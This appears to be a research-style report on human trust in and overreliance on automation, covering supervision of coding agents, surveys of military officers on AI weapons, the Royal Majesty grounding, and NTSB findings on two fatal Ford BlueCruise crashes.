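Approvals can fall for several reasons. Three programmers might all stop approving an agent's individual actions. One believes the agent rarely makes mistakes. Another doubts that but is tired of clicking. The third runs the agent on an isolated copy of her project, interrupts when it goes wrong, and reads every changed line before accepting the result. All three have an approval rate of zero, but the third may supervise the agent more closely than when she approved each step.

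Approvals are weak evidence of supervision. If a programmer approves 100 of an agent's requests in an hour without reading them, the log still records 100 human decisions. If she later lets the agent act without asking, her reliance on it hardly changes.

Other parts of the log can help distinguish between these explanations. If experienced users approve fewer actions but interrupt the agent more often, they have probably changed how they supervise. If interruptions fall too, the users may have become complacent, or the agent may have improved. Researchers could then check whether users still require the agent to get approval on risky tasks, and how many errors they find before accepting the work.

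Supervision after the fact works only if the programmer can undo the agent's actions. She can reject a bad edit, but she may not be able to recover a deleted database, and the office manager cannot easily recall forty payments. A user who stops requiring approval for edits but still requires it for deletions and payments trusts the agent more with some tasks than with others, which is called high functional specificity. A single approval rate would hide this difference.

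### Soldiers, cadets and weapons they have not used

Most surveys of military trust concern systems the respondents have never operated. *Trust but verify: U.S. troops, artificial intelligence, and an uneasy partnership* (Lushenko, 2024) surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the military draws its generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enhanced military technology in an imaginary war and rated their trust in working with it from 1 to 5. Lushenko varied nine features of the technology at random, so differences in average ratings show each feature's effect.

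Officers trusted a system more if it was used for a non-lethal purpose such as gathering intelligence, if humans supervised it, and if it rarely misidentified targets. They also gave higher ratings to systems that caused few civilian deaths and complied with international law. Legality still mattered to them when a system contributed more to the mission.

Lushenko defines trust as a belief that the technology will perform as expected, but the ratings seem to include moral approval. One officer distrusted any system that could kill 1,000 to 2,000 civilians to save at most two soldiers, though the officer might have fully expected such a system to work. Lushenko collected over 800 ratings, which is plenty for comparing features, but they came from fewer than 100 people, who do not represent the wider military.

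Findings on younger people are inconsistent. When Lushenko repeated the experiment with nearly 500 American officer cadets, they were more trusting than the senior officers. They were also more willing to accept misidentified targets, particularly if the system contributed most to the mission. iHLS's *Enhancing Trust in Manned-Unmanned Teams* describes a survey of 800 officer cadets and midshipmen in Australia, most of whom would not deploy alongside fully autonomous lethal weapons. iHLS concludes that frontline personnel are more apprehensive than their commanders, but the respondents were still in training, and Lushenko's comparison suggests the opposite. The questions also differed, since the Australian result concerns full autonomy and the American scenarios included human supervision.

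The F-16 study allows a closer comparison between systems pilots have used and systems they can only imagine, because the researchers also asked about two future systems. One would prevent midair collisions, and the other was an autonomous aircraft that would fly as a pilot's wingman. Pilots feared that the collision system would interfere with their flying, much as pilots had once feared that Auto-GCAS would. They worried that directing the wingman would add to their work and that no human would be there to make difficult decisions.

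Flying with Auto-GCAS eased much of pilots' worry about interference, so their objections to a system they have only imagined are a poor guide to how they will feel after using it. This may not hold for an autonomous wingman. Auto-GCAS performs one manoeuvre in one kind of emergency, but a wingman would have to make many decisions in changing circumstances, which Roff and Danks thought would make autonomous weapons hard to trust.

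### A questionnaire for armed systems

General trust questionnaires omit risks such as a machine firing on its own side. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, therefore set out to write questions for soldiers who work with armed drones and four-legged robots. They consulted experienced soldiers and asked respondents to choose between the machine and a human "battle buddy" for tasks such as providing covering fire and guarding a flank. This comparison suits the decision soldiers face because, as Wisniewski and colleagues argued, reliance depends on the alternative as well as on the machine.

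The team collected data from 114 soldiers at six kinds of event:

| Event | Soldiers |
|---|---|
| Table-top war game | 13 |
| Demonstrations of armed drones | 10 |
| Virtual battlefield | 26 |
| Mock battles between units | 18 |
| Exercises with networked equipment | 23 |
| Live firing with a drone or a robot | 24 |

These events range from imagined use to something close to real use. In the war game, soldiers planned attacks first without robots and then with machines the Army might have in 2030 and 2040. In the mock battles, 11 members of a platoon rated their trust before and after training, and again after missions of increasing size. The live firing with drones ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers working with it completed a round of practice.

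The questionnaire did not produce a clear measure of trust. Mezzacappa and colleagues ran a factor analysis on answers from 67 soldiers across three events and found four groups of questions. The first was about whether the machine worked and followed the mission plan, the second about its negligence or danger, and the third about how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained favourable statements about trust that unexpectedly counted against it. The researchers blamed questions that were confusing or combined two judgements. For example, a soldier who thinks a drone is accurate but dangerous cannot give one answer about whether it is "accurate and safe".

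Some of the separation between groups may be real, since a drone can follow its plan perfectly and still endanger the soldiers beneath it. But 67 soldiers is a small sample for a factor analysis, and telling a real distinction from the effects of wording would require a larger one.

### Why a rise in trust is hard to interpret

People who dislike a system can stop using it, and surveys of current users then leave them out. Suppose 100 drivers try an assistance system and rate their trust at 5 out of 7 on average, but 40 of them rate it at 3 and stop using it. The average among the remaining 60 is 6.3, although nobody has changed their mind. A comparison of new and experienced users of a coding agent has the same weakness if doubtful users leave early. F-16 pilots could not choose another aircraft, but they could decline a survey or switch Auto-GCAS off.

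The system may change as well. Lyons's team passed pilots' comments to the engineers, who used them to improve Auto-GCAS, so part of the rise in trust may reflect a better system. Coding agents change more often. If users manually approve fewer actions after six months, they may have come to trust the same agent more, or they may be responding sensibly to a new model. Researchers could compare new and experienced users of the same version in the same week, but the experienced users would still be people who had chosen to keep using the agent.

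Even a perfect record of how much people trust a system would not show how much trust is justified. After the first year, Ho and colleagues concluded that pilots generally trusted Auto-GCAS appropriately, while Lyons rated that trust as moderate at best. Two years later, Lyons called it very high and universal. Both levels could be reasonable given the evidence pilots had at the time. But both could match what the system can do only if it had improved a great deal in between, or if the two descriptions leave out how pilots judged particular functions.

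Engineers could narrow the question by reviewing flight recordings to count how many activations were necessary and how many dangerous dives the system missed. Researchers could then compare those counts with pilots' own estimates.

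## Accident investigations

Accident investigators work backwards from a failure to reconstruct what the system did, what evidence its operators had and how long they had to act on it, sometimes to a fraction of a second. The operators' beliefs are harder to recover, because investigators can only ask about them afterwards or infer them from behaviour. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has blamed overreliance on automation in accidents involving vehicles from a cruise ship in 1995 to two hands-free cars in 2024.

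### A ship seventeen miles off course

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston around midday on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot followed a planned route using positions from a GPS receiver. The NTSB (1997) found that the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose about 52 minutes into the voyage. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading. Nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect the switch, so it stopped correcting for wind and current.

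The ship drifted west-southwest until it ran aground near Nantucket at about 10.25 the next evening. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The error grew by an average of half a mile an hour over roughly 33 hours, so an officer who compared one hour's position with the last would have noticed little. The receiver's warning light flashed throughout, but according to Marine Link, a trade publication, it was in a chart room that officers seldom visited at sea.

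Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn (2003), who reanalysed the accident, note that the bridge system also included a Loran-C unit, which calculates position from radio stations on land. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal* reports that Loran-C data confirmed the ship's true position after the grounding. If the unit had been working all day, an officer could have found the error hours earlier by comparing it with the GPS.

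During the last evening, the evidence became harder to miss. A lookout saw high red lights, but nobody told the captain, who checked the chart and the planned track and left the bridge. Then a lookout reported "blue and white water dead ahead", and the second officer did nothing. A depth alarm should have sounded earlier, as the ship crossed two other shoals, but the crew had left it set at zero instead of three metres, according to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*.

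### Two crashes in hands-free mode

BlueCruise steers a Ford and controls its speed on approved highways. The driver may let go of the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over. The system works on 97 per cent of the US and Canadian highways that have no junctions or traffic lights, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026). NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) is the final report on two night-time crashes in which Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered away.

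On 24 February 2024, a Ford driver in San Antonio, Texas, was following directions on his car's central screen to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in the middle lane of a straight, lit highway with little traffic. He had a clear view of it for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at 75 mph. A woman who was driving ahead of him and not using cruise control had changed lanes just in time to avoid it.

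A camera in the Ford tracked where the driver was looking. It triggered an alert 29 seconds before the crash and another 8 seconds before, each time after he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds. At the second alert he was nearly 900 feet from the Honda, far enough to see it and stop. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen for a total of four seconds and at the road for one second, in three glances of 0.4 seconds or less. The Honda's driver, who had probably drunk nearly four times the amount at which Texas law presumes impairment, died in the crash.

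The Ford driver told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all". He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. He may have believed it, because he had looked up several times. The NTSB cites an experiment in which people who watched very short clips of road scenes missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57 per cent of trials when only 1 per cent of the scenes contained a hazard. Brief glances at an almost empty highway could likewise have left the driver feeling that he had checked it.

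The second crash happened in Philadelphia at 3.16 a.m. on 3 March. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of a highway, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A 23-year-old woman hit the Elantra at 72 mph in roadworks with a 45 mph limit, and both of the other drivers died. Because the road curved, she could have seen the Elantra for about five seconds at most, compared with nearly eight at 45 mph. A car that swerved around it just ahead of her may have blocked her view for part of those five seconds.

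The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, compared with the state's standard of 0.08, and a blood test also found cannabis. A picture taken by the driver-facing camera two seconds before impact shows her facing forward and holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

The NTSB said in the title of its 31 March 2026 press release announcing the findings that overreliance on automation had "contributed" to the crashes, but its final report lists overreliance as part of the probable cause of both. In San Antonio, the probable cause was distraction that stemmed from overreliance. In Philadelphia, it was alcohol impairment together with distraction that stemmed from overreliance and misuse. The report lists the San Antonio car's failure to detect the Honda only as a contributing factor.

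### Why the cars did not brake

Both cars were travelling above 65 mph, and Ford designed their cruise control not to slow down at those speeds for a stopped vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system without that cut-off, but it brakes only when the combined radar and camera data give a confidence score of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, and the confidence score was 0.

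The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph cut-off. It warned that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, and that emergency braking might not detect vehicles at night without tail lights. It also said that emergency braking detected stationary vehicles at any speed up to the car's maximum. Yet Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to identify a stationary vehicle confidently enough to brake in such conditions. A driver who had read the whole manual could still have believed the car would stop. By contrast, drivers in the simulator experiments by Kraus and colleagues who had heard about white lorries knew what to look for.

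Ford had its system ignore stationary objects at high speed to avoid false alarms. Radar can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. Stopped vehicles are so rare compared with signs and bridges that even if a system were fairly accurate, most of its braking could be unnecessary, just as most of the drone's crack flags were false. Many drivers would switch such a system off and lose its protection, an example of undertrust leading to disuse.

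The designers of the Air Force's ground-collision system made a similar choice when they put avoiding interference ahead of preventing crashes. But that system backs up a pilot who is normally flying the aircraft. BlueCruise steers and brakes the car itself, so when it misses a hazard, a driver who has had little to do must respond. Suppressing false alarms may also add to overtrust, because a driver whose car never brakes for a bridge gets no sign that its sensors have trouble telling a bridge from a stopped car.

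Drivers could also turn off emergency braking for the rest of a trip and keep using BlueCruise. Neither driver had done so, but the NTSB recommended that Ford require emergency braking to be on while BlueCruise is in use. A new federal standard will do more to prevent crashes into stationary vehicles. From September 2029, most new cars will have to avoid hitting them at up to 62 mph and at least begin to brake at up to about 90 mph, including at night.

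### What the car counted as attention

Ford's monitoring system classified both drivers as attentive throughout the last five seconds. Its timer reset whenever it detected the driver looking at the road for at least 0.2 seconds. A driver who repeatedly looked at the central screen for 4.8 seconds and then at the road for 0.2 seconds could therefore spend 96 per cent of a journey looking at the screen without an alert. At 75 mph, the car would travel more than 500 feet between glances at the road.

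The NTSB compared this design with the one that Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates car safety, requires for its top ratings:

| | Ford's 2022 system | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous look away before an alert | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Alert after a total of 10 seconds in 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds for repeated short looks |
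| Phone held at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The San Antonio driver might have received an earlier or an extra alert under the European rules. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That total is slightly too high for those 30 seconds, because the look that triggered the first alert must have begun at least 34 seconds before the crash. The data also don't show whether he looked at the road for two seconds between the alerts, which would have reset the European count.

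After the Philadelphia crash, investigators seated a man in the same model of car and had him hold a phone where the driver had apparently held hers. Whenever he looked at the phone, the system recorded him as looking through the windscreen. The camera sits on the steering column and points at the driver's face, so it cannot detect an object between the wheel and the road that blocks the driver's view.

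In both cases, alerts sounded less than half a minute before the crash, and the driver looked up. By the system's measure, the alerts worked. But they indicated only where to look, and a driver who gets no further alert may conclude that he is paying enough attention.

The NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars detect repeated short glances and distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require this of all manufacturers. It repeated an older request for technology that stops drunk people from driving. Other recommendations cover data recording, limits on speeding with BlueCruise, and federal guidelines for designs that keep drivers involved instead of just checking where they look.

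### What Ford knew and how it replied

Ford had studied driver confusion before it released BlueCruise in 2021. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential documents that Ford gave to NHTSA. In Ford's 2018 study, more than 40 people drove a Cadillac with General Motors' hands-free system. One in four wrongly believed the system would steer the car back if it left its lane. Eighty per cent missed the first flashing light signalling them to take over, though they noticed later warnings. Some worried they would become complacent.

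In 2019, Ford tested its own system on a California highway. Sixty per cent of drivers made the same mistake about leaving the lane, and 10 per cent did not respond to the first prompts to take control. Ford told The Wall Street Journal that it then improved the dashboard graphics and messages, and that nearly everyone in pre-launch tests understood the critical features after one drive. It has found no sign of confusion among customers since.

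These studies show that Ford knew drivers could misunderstand their role, but the reported questions were about steering, so the studies do not show that Ford knew drivers would expect the car to brake for stopped vehicles. A test after one drive also reveals little about attention months later. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new and driven nearly 12,000 miles in it, and the NTSB concluded that he understood how BlueCruise worked.

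Skores, in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, quotes Ford's reply that the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is consistent with the report, which found no mechanical defects in either car. The NTSB criticized the design, and a system can work as designed and still fail the driver. Cruise control that does not respond to a stopped car at 75 mph, for example, has no defect in Ford's sense. In a statement carried by ArcaMax, Ford also called alcohol impairment a key factor, but the impaired driver in San Antonio was in the Honda, not the Ford.

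### How long the operators had

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had more than a day to compare two instruments, GPS and Loran-C. The San Antonio driver had about 12 seconds to notice one car, and the Philadelphia driver had five at most. The extra time did not make the ship's officers more likely to check, because they had no set time for it and could always put it off. A rule requiring hourly comparisons would have suited the ship, but no such rule can help a driver who has only a few seconds to act. The driver has to be watching already, or the car has to detect the hazard.

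During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. A ship's officer who doubts the GPS can slow down while he checks, and an unsure driver can brake, but a missile crew that waits to check whether an aircraft is hostile risks being attacked. Telling such a crew to trust its system less would reduce the risk to friendly aircraft but increase the risk from real missiles, unless the crew also had a better way to distinguish between the two.

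A long record of reliable performance explains some of these accidents better than others. It fits the San Antonio driver, who had thousands of miles in which to learn that the system usually worked. The NTSB could not establish how much experience the Philadelphia driver had with BlueCruise. Her car's log shows that she had switched to hands-free mode less than 90 seconds before the crash.

### Inferring trust after the event

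The NTSB interviewed neither Ford driver. It inferred overreliance from where they were looking, what they were holding and their failure to respond. It defines overreliance as using automation without monitoring it properly, or in situations it is not designed for. This describes misuse, which can happen without overtrust. The San Antonio driver may have thought BlueCruise would stop for the Honda, or he may have known it might not but been too absorbed in finding a charger to think about it.

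In his case, it is reasonable to infer that he was counting on the car to steer. Many drivers glance at a navigation screen for about a second, with or without automation, but looks of five seconds or more at 75 mph are much harder to explain otherwise.

The evidence is weaker for the Philadelphia driver. The NTSB argues that the way she held her phone allowed her to avoid alerts, but nobody knows whether she held it that way for that reason. Alcohol alone could explain her speeding, phone use and slow reaction. The log also records that her eyes were off the road at 77 mph about two minutes before the crash, when BlueCruise was available but not engaged. Ford designed this log to cover periods when the system is on, so the entry may be unreliable. If it is correct, she was already looking away without BlueCruise. The NTSB says that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either crash,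 although it could not determine how familiar she was with it.

In some earlier investigations of partly automated cars, the NTSB inferred that drivers were disengaged because they had failed to respond to an obvious hazard in time. Each time, it attributed the disengagement to overreliance. If a missed hazard is enough to show overreliance, every such crash will seem to confirm the theory, including those in which the driver would have missed the hazard anyway.

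Investigators can use recorded data to correct what people say, but they often depend on the manufacturer to read it. Ford had to decode the data from both crashed cars. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded what the sensors detected recorded nothing. The Wall Street Journal describes a later crash in Ohio in which a pickup hit a guardrail. The driver's wife, a Ford engineer, said that he had tried to turn BlueCruise off and could not. Ford said its data showed that BlueCruise had been inactive for at least 20 seconds and that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down. Ford may well be right, but it had the most to lose if the driver's account was true.

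### Counting crashes without counting journeys

An investigation starts with an accident, so it cannot show how often the same behaviour ends safely. Ford says BlueCruise has covered more than half a billion miles. Two fatal crashes in that distance would be one per 250 million miles. But hands-free mode works only on highways without junctions, where driving is easier, so a fair judgement of its safety would require a comparison with manual driving on the same roads in similar conditions.

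They would also need a complete count of the crashes. Manufacturers must report serious crashes to NHTSA if partial automation was on shortly beforehand, but they can report only the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents by December 2025, about 85 per cent of the total for all manufacturers, while Ford had reported 35. Most of Tesla's reports came from data that its cars send automatically, so much of the gap may reflect how well each company detects crashes.

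Comparisons between similar cars avoid part of this problem. The NTSB cites research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety on older Nissan and BMW models, in which cars with partial automation crashed no less often than similar cars with only warnings and emergency braking. The result suggests that steering assistance added convenience but no measurable safety, though the research did not cover BlueCruise.

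Undertrust is even harder to count. If a driver turns off emergency braking after several false alarms and later hits a stopped car, investigators may record only that the system was off. If she never hits anything, nobody investigates. Accident reports will therefore contain many more cases of people who relied on a machine for too long than of people who gave up one that would have helped them.

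### Who gets the blame

Saying that an operator trusted a machine too much tends to put the fault with the operator, although changing either the operator or the machine could correct the mismatch between them. The NTSB's probable causes for the BlueCruise crashes both begin with the driver's failure to respond, and the authorities charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence. That case had no trial date as of a March 2026 Associated Press report on the crashes, carried by WTOP. In the same report, the engineering professor Missy Cummings put more weight on the design, arguing that people who are allowed to take their hands off the wheel will probably take their minds off driving too.

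The recommendations are consistent with Cummings. The NTSB addressed all of the new ones to Ford and federal agencies, reasoning that warnings have a limited effect on drivers and that a design which keeps them involved works better. A drunk driver can be responsible for a crash even if a better speed limiter would have made it less severe, but punishing the driver does not change the design of future cars.

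After the *Royal Majesty* ran aground, the NTSB named the officers' overreliance on the bridge system as the probable cause. It listed inadequate international standards for training and for bridge system design as contributing factors. In another letter, the NTSB (1997) described faults in how the components exchanged data, including a GPS receiver that failed to identify its mode to the rest of the system. In contrast to Cummings, Professional Mariner complained that the investigation had focused on automation "to the virtual exclusion of basics". Ignoring a report of shallow water ahead is poor watchkeeping regardless of how the ship finds its position.

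Investigators could test these explanations by studying other users of the same equipment. In The Royal Gazette's *A loose wire led to Majesty grounding*, the manufacturer of the *Royal Majesty*'s bridge system said at least 200 other vessels also had it. The logbooks of those that arrived safely would have shown how often their officers compared GPS with Loran-C. If most of them also sailed for a day without making the comparison, a more careful crew on one ship would have done little to prevent the next grounding. If most made it every hour, the *Royal Majesty*'s officers would bear more of the blame.
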